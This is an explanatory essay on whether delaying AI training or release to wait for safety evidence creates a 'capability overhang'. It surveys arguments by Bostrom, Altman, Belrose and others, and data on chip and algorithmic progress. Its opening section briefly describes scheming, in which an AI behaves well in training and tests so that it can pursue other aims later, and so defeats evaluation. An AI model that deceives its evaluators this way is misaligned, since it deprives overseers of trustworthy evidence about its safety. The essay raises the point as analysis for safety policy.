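# Capability overhang as a cost of delaying AI deployment to wait for safety evidence

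## Waiting for safety evidence and the overhang objection

AI developers and the governments that regulate them sometimes hold back a system until they have better evidence that it is safe. Proponents of the overhang objection argue against this, pointing out that chips and training methods keep improving during the delay. They expect AI capability to jump when the delay ends, because developers can then use all the accumulated improvements at once. The overhang is the gap between current capability and what developers could quickly reach if the restriction were lifted. If the proponents are right, a delay meant to reduce danger only postpones some of it, and may add to it.

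Safety evidence is any test result, research finding, or operating experience that changes how likely people think a system is to be dangerous. Much of the demand for it comes from the possibility of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training and tests in order to pursue other aims later. A scheming system would pass its tests because passing serves those aims, so its developer learns less from a good score than a carmaker learns from a successful brake test, and repeating the same kind of test adds little. Better evidence might come from methods for reading a model's internal computations, or from experiments in which researchers deliberately train a deceptive model and check whether their detectors catch it. The argument for waiting is that this work takes time.

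### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the expected gain from deciding later with more information instead of committing now. Suppose a woman wants to buy a house and thinks there is a one in five chance that its foundations are failing. Buying it would leave her £40,000 better off if the foundations are sound and £100,000 worse off if they are failing, so buying today has an expected gain of 0.8 × £40,000 − 0.2 × £100,000, or £12,000. If she waits for a surveyor who never misses a fault, she will buy only if the house is sound, and her expected gain rises to £32,000. Waiting is therefore worth £20,000 to her, less the rent she pays in the meantime and the expected loss from the risk that another buyer steps in.

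If the surveyor misses half of all failing foundations, the value of waiting falls to £10,000. A surveyor who writes the same report on every house makes waiting worthless, and developers who rely on tests that a scheming system can pass may be close to that position. Waiting also has value only if the buyer is prepared to walk away. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same condition to AI. He observes that safety work can both make a system less dangerous and reveal how dangerous it is, and that testing has value only if decision-makers let the results affect whether they deploy.

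A house buyer who waits for a survey keeps paying rent and may lose the house to another buyer, but the wait doesn't usually make the house more dangerous to move into. According to the overhang objection, AI does become more dangerous to deploy the longer developers wait for safety evidence.

### What a delay can hold back

A modern AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and developers can increase it by using more chips, using better chips, or running their chips for longer. They can also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its training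 compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result therefore quadruples its effective compute.

Once training ends, the developer still has to decide who may use the model. It can keep the model for its own staff, who may use it for software work or for research into the next model, and give the public access later or never. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists stopping a training run, judging a model safe to release and pulling a model from use as separate decisions that each need public standards.

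A training pause halts or caps the training of more capable models. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public, but its developer may keep training and using models internally. People developed the overhang argument with training pauses in mind, and it is easiest to state in that form. During a release delay, the best model in the world may keep improving out of public sight.

### How the argument developed

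The idea of an overhang is older than the dispute over delays. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long a machine of roughly human ability would take to become vastly more able than any human. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort put into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of getting improvement from that effort). Extra hardware was one area where recalcitrance might be low, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines the term as a situation in which, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware already exists to run many copies.

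In this older picture, the hardware sits unused only because no one yet knows how to write the program. A participant in the reading group asked why a project would leave extra hardware unused all the way up to human level if it was cheap and useful. A training pause gives a reason that the 2014 version lacked, since a rule would stop developers from using chips they knew how to use.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used overhang in an argument about timing. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the company's words AI systems "generally smarter than humans", could arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff from AGI to far more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. An early arrival seemed to them easier to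 coordinate. It also seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning fewer available chips that had not yet been used for larger training runs. A slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

OpenAI drew the related lesson that releasing a succession of gradually stronger models lets people and institutions learn from each one while the stakes are fairly low. This complicates the case for waiting for safety evidence, because operating experience is itself evidence, and a developer that withholds a model collects less of it.

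Altman had not mentioned a moratorium in connection with overhang, but *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". It also argues that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. This trade-off was central to much of the later debate.

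In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk publish, ran a debate on pausing. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made the most forceful case against a pause.

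Nora Belrose noted that most pause proposals would stop the training of larger models but leave chip research alone, because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and much of science. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement for training immediately. She acknowledged that lifting it in stages would make the jump smaller, but argued that the chips available for training would still improve faster than they would have without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule.

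Belrose worried that the jump would disrupt alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. She saw alignment as a feedback loop in which researchers watch how a system behaves, decide what to correct and intervene. When each system is only modestly stronger than the last, they can also use well-tested older systems to help. A sudden jump leaves little time for any of this, and she attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps.

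She also thought that a pause would gain little. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She saw the mostly theoretical work done before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a warning of what alignment research looks like without capable models to study. She was also less worried about scheming than many advocates of delay are. Training adjusts a model's weights directly, so she expected it to affect a secret plan just as it affects anything else in the network, and almost surely to make the plan less likely. Someone who believes this has less reason to wait for evidence about scheming.

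She also had reasons other than overhang for opposing a pause. She expected a pause in some countries to push research into others with looser rules, and she feared that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote for the same debate, was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and focused on the chance that a pause would never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% probability that society would impose legal limits on advanced AI with no fixed expiry date, delaying it by more than ten years. He argued that overhang might lead governments to keep extending a pause. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump in capabilities when it ends. Because everyone can foresee this, officials may hesitate to lift the pause, or may lift it very slowly. Fear of a jump could therefore do harm by prolonging the pause, even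 if the jump never happened.

Barnett tied the same worry to the standard of proof. Many people in the debate most feared an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove before release that an AI was not doing this, he did not think they could do it in six months, and he doubted they could do it in decades. A pause that lasts until they have proof would then be extended by default. His point applies to anyone who waits for safety evidence without first deciding how much is enough.

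Some people who thought further scaling was dangerous shared part of the concern. *We're not ready*, an essay from the same period, warns that training models even slightly bigger than the state of the art adds to the risks. Yet its author feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a temporary ban on large training runs, with no limit on better algorithms, improvements made after the main training run, or the supply of chips. The end of such a ban "might lead to extraordinarily fast progress", with a more intense international race than there would have been otherwise.

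The argument reappeared in Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects, including covert programmes, a shift of AI work into the military, and a short moratorium that hardens into a permanent ban. Overhang is the eleventh. In his version, algorithms accumulate alongside hardware. He also adds a loss that was not part of the 2014 idea, which is that the world would have no chance to learn to live with weaker AI before strong AI arrived. In his extreme case, the pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

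### The argument in five premises

Proponents seldom set out every step. Written in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Inputs keep growing during the delay. Manufacturers go on making more and better chips, researchers go on finding better methods, or both.
2. The inputs turn into capability quickly afterwards. Developers can soon convert what has accumulated into stronger models, so that progress runs faster than normal for a time, back towards the level expected without the delay. This is catch-up.
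3. The delay ends suddenly. The restriction lapses, collapses or comes off all at once, instead of easing in steps.
4. A faster climb is more dangerous. Passing through the same range of capability in less time raises the chance of catastrophe.
5. The added danger exceeds what the delay gained, in research, in preparation and in time.

A sharp jump in capability after a pause requires developers to be both legally free and practically able to use the accumulated inputs at once. If a government lifted a ban overnight, developers might still need a year to build data centres and assemble teams before the new chips made any difference. Developers might also be ready to use everything at once but face a legal cap that rises a little each quarter.

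The speed of catch-up after a pause also affects risk only under a certain condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast an AI laboratory should advance, states this condition in terms of hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, faster catch-up can add risk. If it rises only in proportion, covering the same stretch of capability in half the time doubles the hazard during that period but leaves the total risk for the stretch unchanged.

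*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023 by a critic of the overhang objection, illustrates the basic intuition behind the objection with two scenarios. In one, AI gains one capability point in each of ten periods. In the other, it stands still for nine periods and gains all ten points in the last. Someone who expects to learn most from the stronger models will prefer steady growth, because it leaves several periods in which to study them. The essay grants that this preference is reasonable, but argues that it assumes that the danger begins near ten points rather than at seven or two, that the last period delivers all ten points rather than four, and that lessons from models that are still harmless carry over to dangerous ones.

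### Harmful, or only less helpful

The same essay separates two conclusions people draw from overhang. The stronger is that a pause does net harm, and the weaker is that a pause helps less than a simple estimate would suggest.

A hypothetical example shows how overhang can make a pause delay dangerous capabilities by less than the length of the pause. Suppose developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months, and a government imposes a 12-month training pause today. A simple estimate puts the dangerous level at month 36. But if the chips and methods accumulated by the end of the pause shorten the later climb from 24 months to 16, developers reach that level at month 28, and the pause delays it by four months rather than 12. Researchers then have 16 months with steadily improving models instead of 24, plus the year of the pause to work with older ones.

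That is enough for the weaker conclusion, which requires growing inputs and some catch-up. It can hold even if the restriction is lifted in stages and faster progress is no more dangerous than slow progress. The stronger conclusion holds only if the eight lost months and any danger from the speed itself together outweigh the benefits of the year of research during the pause and the four-month delay in arrival. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* traces this conclusion to two beliefs: that most progress in alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and that the rebound will be so fast that researchers will know less at a given level of capability than they would have without the pause. Its author would start out sceptical because the claim is that a side effect of delay outweighs the direct effect.

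A supporter of delay can accept the weaker conclusion, expect less benefit from delay, and still support it. Belrose argued for the stronger conclusion, at least for pauses that governments carry out imperfectly, the only kind she expected. Barnett left the question open for short pauses. Bostrom gives no probability for the overhang item on his list, and he favours a short pause before full deployment in many of the cases he models.

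## The different gaps that are called overhang

People use "overhang" for at least five different gaps, and a delay that widens one of them may shrink another. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short forum post, reports that its author's friends disagreed about what "hardware overhang" means. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. On this view, the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods.

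### Unused chips and unapplied methods

Compute overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training runs if a restriction went away. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a developer could do a run of 10^27 within six months of the cap ending. The compute overhang is then one order of magnitude.

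The six-month limit matters because a developer can always build another data centre given enough time, so without a limit almost anything would count as overhang. The relevant number of chips is what one developer could bring together for a single training run, which is far less than the world's total supply. This includes chips that serve chatbot customers, since the developer could switch them to training, though it would lose revenue.

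Developers usually have some room to scale up before a pause begins, because they haven't yet spent all they could. If a developer could have tripled its largest training run the day before the pause, and could multiply it by 30 the day after it ends, the pause accounts for a factor of ten, and only that factor is a cost of the delay.

Algorithmic overhang comes from better methods that researchers have found but not yet applied at full scale. Its size is the factor by which those methods would cut the compute needed to match the best existing model. If a developer ends a pause with 30 times as much training compute and methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute can rise 90-fold.

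Better chips and better methods both make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats them together as performance per unit of money spent on compute, but a delay can affect them differently. A cap on the number of operations stops developers from using better chips to train a larger model, but it doesn't stop them from using better methods. They can retrain at the permitted size whenever they find an improvement, so their models get stronger during the cap and fewer unused methods accumulate. The exceptions are methods that help only in larger runs, some of which exist according to AI Impacts. If a government halts training altogether, every new method that requires training has to wait.

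"Algorithmic overhang" also comes up in discussions of ideas that nobody has found yet. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* lists missing technical insights as one of four possible reasons why no one has built a superintelligence. A pause can't store up insights that nobody has had, so they aren't part of the gap discussed here.

### Withheld models and unused abilities

The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. One can measure it in benchmark points or in months until the public gets an equally capable model. The gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same. For example, if a developer always releases a model six months after finishing it and progress becomes twice as fast, the gap in points doubles. Outsiders will often struggle to measure either gap because the developer may not publish its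 internal models' scores.

When a developer releases a model it has held back, the public sees a jump in capability that the developer's own staff did not. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that holding back a model may just mean that someone else releases a similar one later. The public then sees a larger jump than if the first developer had released its model when it was ready.

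The use gap is the difference between what released models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI now uses "capability overhang" in this sense, and its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had heard the idea repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Osborne, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, uses the term differently, for a gap between those who take advantage of AI tools and everybody else. None of these statements is about restricting developers.

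OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as a typical subscriber. Even among active users of the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. But these figures either compare users with each other or count those who have never used a feature. OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison doesn't measure the most the tools could do.

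A better measure would be the share of work tasks that models can do minus the share people use them for. The National cites Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research which found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, but no one has a matching figure for the hours in which it could have helped. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, is suspicious of the idea. He thinks talk of a gap lets OpenAI avoid saying that it lacks clear product-market fit, since many people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day.

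### Product overhang as an argument for a pause

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same gap to argue that a training pause would hurt the economy less than people fear. In a June interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said the world was in "a massive product overhang". He expected that if developers stopped training new models, businesses would keep finding valuable uses for the existing ones, which would produce large and continuing growth. He thought people would still be getting better at using current models even after a ten-year halt.

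Reed asked why Irving was so confident when the gains were not already showing up in growth statistics. Irving pointed to how useful the models had become for programming and to his own experience of learning to use them better. He acknowledged a trade-off, because stronger models do more things and probably do them more cheaply, but he preferred to forgo those benefits in exchange for time to work on safety.

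Whether Irving is right about the growth depends on why people use so little of what the models can do. If companies need years to connect models to their data and reorganise their work, as The National argues, a pause gives them time to do it and Irving is probably right. If Evans is right that many people have no use for the models, we should expect much less growth from the gap.

Either way, product overhang affects how much is lost by waiting, but closing it during a pause would not reduce the danger of a later jump. It could even make the jump bigger. If businesses used existing models far more, developers would buy more chips to serve them, and could use those chips for training when the pause ended.

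### Surplus hardware when human-level AI arrives

Overhang originally meant spare hardware for copying or speeding up the first human-level system. This gap matters later, once such a system exists. One could measure it as the number of copies that the available chips could run.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, sets out the reasoning in a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the main obstacle to human-level AI, the first project to succeed will probably be using nearly all the computing power it can afford. It will have little left over to run extra copies, and further growth will depend on how quickly chips improve. If software is the main obstacle, chips will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once. Sandberg concluded that it was hard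 to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe how copies could soon outnumber people if the transition comes late.

Some people took this as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems would always need a large share of the world's computing power. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would be suicidal because a solution to alignment is too far off.

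The case for hurrying is also weaker because modern models take far more chips to train than to run. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 specialised chips but could run it on about eight. On those numbers, the chips that trained the model could run 1,250 copies of it. The reader added that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so the mismatch grows as models do. AI Impacts replied that this use of "overhang" had become less common, but that the mismatch was worth noticing. A single training run could produce a capability no one had before, and anyone with the weights could then run many copies. The GPT-4 figures are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, there will be a large surplus of computing power when human-level AI arrives, with or without a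 delay.

### What each kind of delay does to each gap

The table compares each measure with what would have happened without it, assuming that the measure works as intended and that governments change nothing else.

| Measure | Compute overhang | Algorithmic overhang | Release gap | Use gap | Surplus hardware at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on all training, free sale of chips | Widens | Widens | Narrows as developers release finished models | Narrows | Widens |
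| Cap on training compute, free sale of chips | Widens | Widens for methods that need larger runs | Little change | Narrows | Widens |
| Ban on public release only | No change | No change | Widens | Narrows, then jumps on release | Little change |
| Ban on chip production only | Narrows | Little change | Little change | Unclear, since users need chips too | Narrows |
| Slower spread of research ideas | No change | Little change for the leader, may widen for others | Little change | Narrows | May widen |
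| Finished model kept for internal research | No change | Little change while training continues | Widens, perhaps quickly | Narrows, then jumps on release | Little change |

Compute overhang grows only in the first two rows, where chips keep arriving but developers are not allowed to use them for larger training runs. A cap can also greatly increase the surplus at human level. If better methods make it possible to train a human-level system within the cap, that system will be small compared with the hardware that has accumulated in the meantime.

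A ban on chip production works differently because it restricts the supply of chips. Developers can keep enlarging their training runs until they are using all the chips they can gather, which leaves no compute overhang. When the ban ends, manufacturers have to restart production, so the supply of new chips grows only gradually. A government that wanted to cap training without a large jump afterwards could therefore limit chip production too, so that the overhang could grow no larger than the existing stock of chips allowed.

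Whether slowing the spread of research ideas creates an overhang depends on the definition. AI Impacts says that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to this kind of delay, or to one that makes compute more expensive. That is correct for compute overhang, because developers can still use every chip they can buy. But if ideas spread slowly enough to delay the software for human-level AI while chips keep improving, the software will arrive late, when there is plenty of spare hardware, as Sandberg worried. Making compute more expensive doesn't create this risk, because it also limits the hardware.

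A ban on public release doesn't restrict training, so it creates no compute overhang however long it lasts. Its effect on the release gap depends on what the developer does with the finished model during the ban. If the developer neither uses the model nor trains another, the gap stays fixed. If its staff use the model to help with research on the next one, the internal frontier may advance faster than before while the public still has only the older models.

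Internal research using finished models could add a lot to the algorithmic overhang during a training pause, even if it adds nothing while training continues. Suppose a government forbids new training runs but lets developers use the models they have. Researchers could use those models to look for better training methods, which nobody would be allowed to apply until the pause ended.

### The dispute over what Altman meant

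Commenters on OpenAI's February 2023 post disagreed about what Altman meant when he linked an early AGI to a smaller compute overhang. One found the claim puzzling because developers could still spend much more on training. If AGI came very soon, it would come before they had done so, and the overhang would be large.

Another reader took Altman to be talking about a delay. This reader suggested that if everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted that the argument made sense on that interpretation, but distinguished between two kinds of ten-year timeline. Researchers might work steadily and succeed in the tenth year, or stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. Developers leave the intervening improvements unused only in the second case.

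A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* offered another interpretation, in which the gap appears after AGI arrives. The first AGI will probably use its computing power inefficiently, and AI-assisted research might soon find a design that gets much more intelligence from the same computing power. The commenter thought it fairly clear that this gap would be smaller if AGI came early, and wondered whether Altman had meant that.

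Altman's sentence is plausible in some of these senses and doubtful in others, so anyone who relies on it has to pick one sense and keep to it. One argument that fails to do this is that a pause would make the arrival of AGI more abrupt, because a pause delays AGI and there is more surplus hardware when AGI comes late. The claim about surplus hardware comes from Sandberg's case, in which AGI is late because the software is hard, and chips have improved all the while. The conclusion doesn't follow if AGI is late because governments limited the supply of chips. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in chips, as a possible protection against a sudden late breakthrough, though he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

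The same ambiguity affects a later complaint about Altman. When he set out to raise money for chip manufacturing, a reader asked why someone worried about compute overhang would want to speed up the supply of chips. Altman has an answer if overhang means chips that a restriction keeps out of larger training runs, because without a restriction developers can use new chips as they arrive. But if it means spare hardware that could run copies of the first human-level system, more factories would add to the surplus he gave as a reason for building AGI early.

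## What keeps growing while development is on hold

The overhang argument's first premise is that the inputs to AI development keep growing during a delay. How fast they would grow depends mostly on spending. The largest training runs have become about five times bigger every year, mainly because companies keep spending more on them. Nobody knows how much those companies would spend on chips if a government banned the next run.

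### Better chips

The research institute Epoch AI tracks most of these inputs. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation.

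Computing performance per dollar would probably keep improving for a few years during a training pause. Chip makers design each generation long before they sell it, and companies that run existing models also want cheaper computing. The gains are uneven, though. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers would therefore gain more from a pause that spanned a change of chip generation.

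Belrose's forecast that performance per dollar would grow 16-fold in a decade now looks low. At the recent rate of 49% a year, it would double every 1.7 years and grow about 54-fold in ten. But three years of data are little to base a ten-year forecast on, and Epoch AI's longer-run figure is nearer 30% a year. Even 49% is far below what some people in the debate have assumed. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expected a dollar to buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. At 49% a year, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

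### More chips

The number of chips has grown faster than their quality. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, triple the total a year earlier. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing, but more slowly than before. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

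Some of this growth would continue after a pause began. Companies take about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, so they would have many under construction when the pause started. They might cancel some, but a nearly finished data centre is worth completing if they can earn money by running existing models in it.

The world's stock of chips would also keep growing if companies stopped increasing their spending. Suppose they held chip spending flat for two years after 2025, while performance per dollar rose by 49% a year. The stock would grow 3.5-fold, from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 70 million, if we ignore chips that wear out. Spending would have to fall for growth to be much slower than this.

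### Whether companies would keep buying

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into a stronger model. Companies would invest less in chip research, chip factories, AI research and the software that supports large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump in capability after a pause would be more plausible, it argues, if the pause held back only one input while everything else continued at full speed.

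*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, similarly argues that people who build record-breaking cars buy so few jet engines that the engines will improve with or without them. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. The article also argues that hype matters, because investors fund an emerging technology when they expect large future profits. Even a temporary ban gives them a reason to look elsewhere, since they may reasonably doubt that it will be temporary.

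This argument has more force now that so much of the spending depends on expectations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company in that position has to fund further growth from reserves, lenders or shareholders. Lenders and shareholders would want to know what the new chips could earn if no stronger model were coming.

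Supporters of the overhang argument reply that most chips do not train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure includes the chips they use to serve customers, so training took an even smaller share. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely available models, and uses such as image generation and Instagram's recommendation systems.

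Customers also want more computing power than they can get. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If a pause freed the chips now used for training, other customers would be waiting to rent them.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, and so would be more cautious still if their largest customers cut back. A critic replied that physical limits constrain how fast anyone can build chip factories. If the critic is right, manufacturers already have more orders than they can fill, and could lose some without producing any less. I expect physical limits to matter more than manufacturers' caution during a short pause, because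 the 2026 shortage is largely of chips for running models that already exist.

Owners could still switch these chips to training when the pause ended, and companies already rent large blocks of computing power to one another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT appeared, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly turn the same factories over to AI.

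The switch may be less complete next time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. If buyers chose hardware for running agents during a pause, some of their money would go to features that are less useful for training.

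A two-year pause would be more likely to flatten spending on chips than to make it collapse. Existing models bring in revenue, and Irving expects businesses to keep finding new uses for them. But the companies that would have to pause are the ones whose demand is growing fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Without new models to train, they would have much less reason to keep up that pace.

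### Altman's plans for more chips

The growth in chips depends partly on decisions by the same people who warn about overhang. About a year after Altman's post on AGI, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips. The fundraising led critics to accuse him of inconsistency.

Altman's possible defence, that developers can use new chips as they arrive, holds only while nothing restricts them. A larger chip industry makes any later pause riskier, because more chips would pile up each month. Someone who thought this was a serious danger would have a reason to want the industry to grow more slowly. One company could do little to slow it by buying fewer chips, because its rivals would buy them instead, but Altman was proposing to increase the world's supply.

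The overhang argument may still be right, but a government weighing a pause should not treat the growth of chip supply as fixed, especially when the forecast comes from companies that are paying for that growth.

### Better methods

By most estimates, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three or four a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of these estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. A study of the prices of open models found a factor of about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* also estimates about 4, "with substantial uncertainty".

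*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of a benchmark index, it takes the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least training compute, and measures how quickly the compute required fell. A weighted average across the levels gives a 60-fold reduction a year, though the author chose the weights by judgement.

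In that title, "catch-up" means developers reaching a level that others have already reached, not a rebound after a delay. Catching up may be much easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can copy known methods and train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. During a pause there would be no new stronger models to learn from, so the 60-fold rate is a poor guide to what would accumulate.

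### Whether better methods need large experiments

A pause on large training runs might slow both the search for better methods and their use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

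The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of small sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and this gain also depended on scale.

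In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the two changes that depend on scale. The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Without large runs, researchers might not recognise a good idea, because a method that works well at scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

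The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), so the figure for 2023 rests on a very long extrapolation. A small error in the slope of either curve would change it a lot. The study also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who warned of pauses that never end) was more sceptical about what limits on compute can do. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Nine had needed almost no training compute, though some of these had needed many chips for brief tests.

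He then found that a strict cap, equal to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would have prevented only about half of the 36. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have prevented only about half. The number of operations needed for a typical innovation is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 10^24 operations, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

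These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method works at scale, so they understate what the research required. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully and might look for different kinds of improvement. Peter Barnett thinks that, without other restrictions, only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett counts every innovation once, while Gundlach and colleagues weight each one by how much compute it saves. The difference matters a lot for methods like the Transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, so they could have invented it even under a strict cap. Yet most of its benefit appeared only in much larger training runs. Under a cap, researchers might therefore keep finding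 such methods without learning how good they are, and developers could be surprised by the results when they could train at scale again.

How much a pause slows algorithmic progress depends on its terms. A cap near the size of today's largest runs would let researchers run most of their experiments. They would also have better tools than before. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. A ban on all training would slow progress much more, because most research on methods involves training at least some small models.

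### Data, practice tasks and staff

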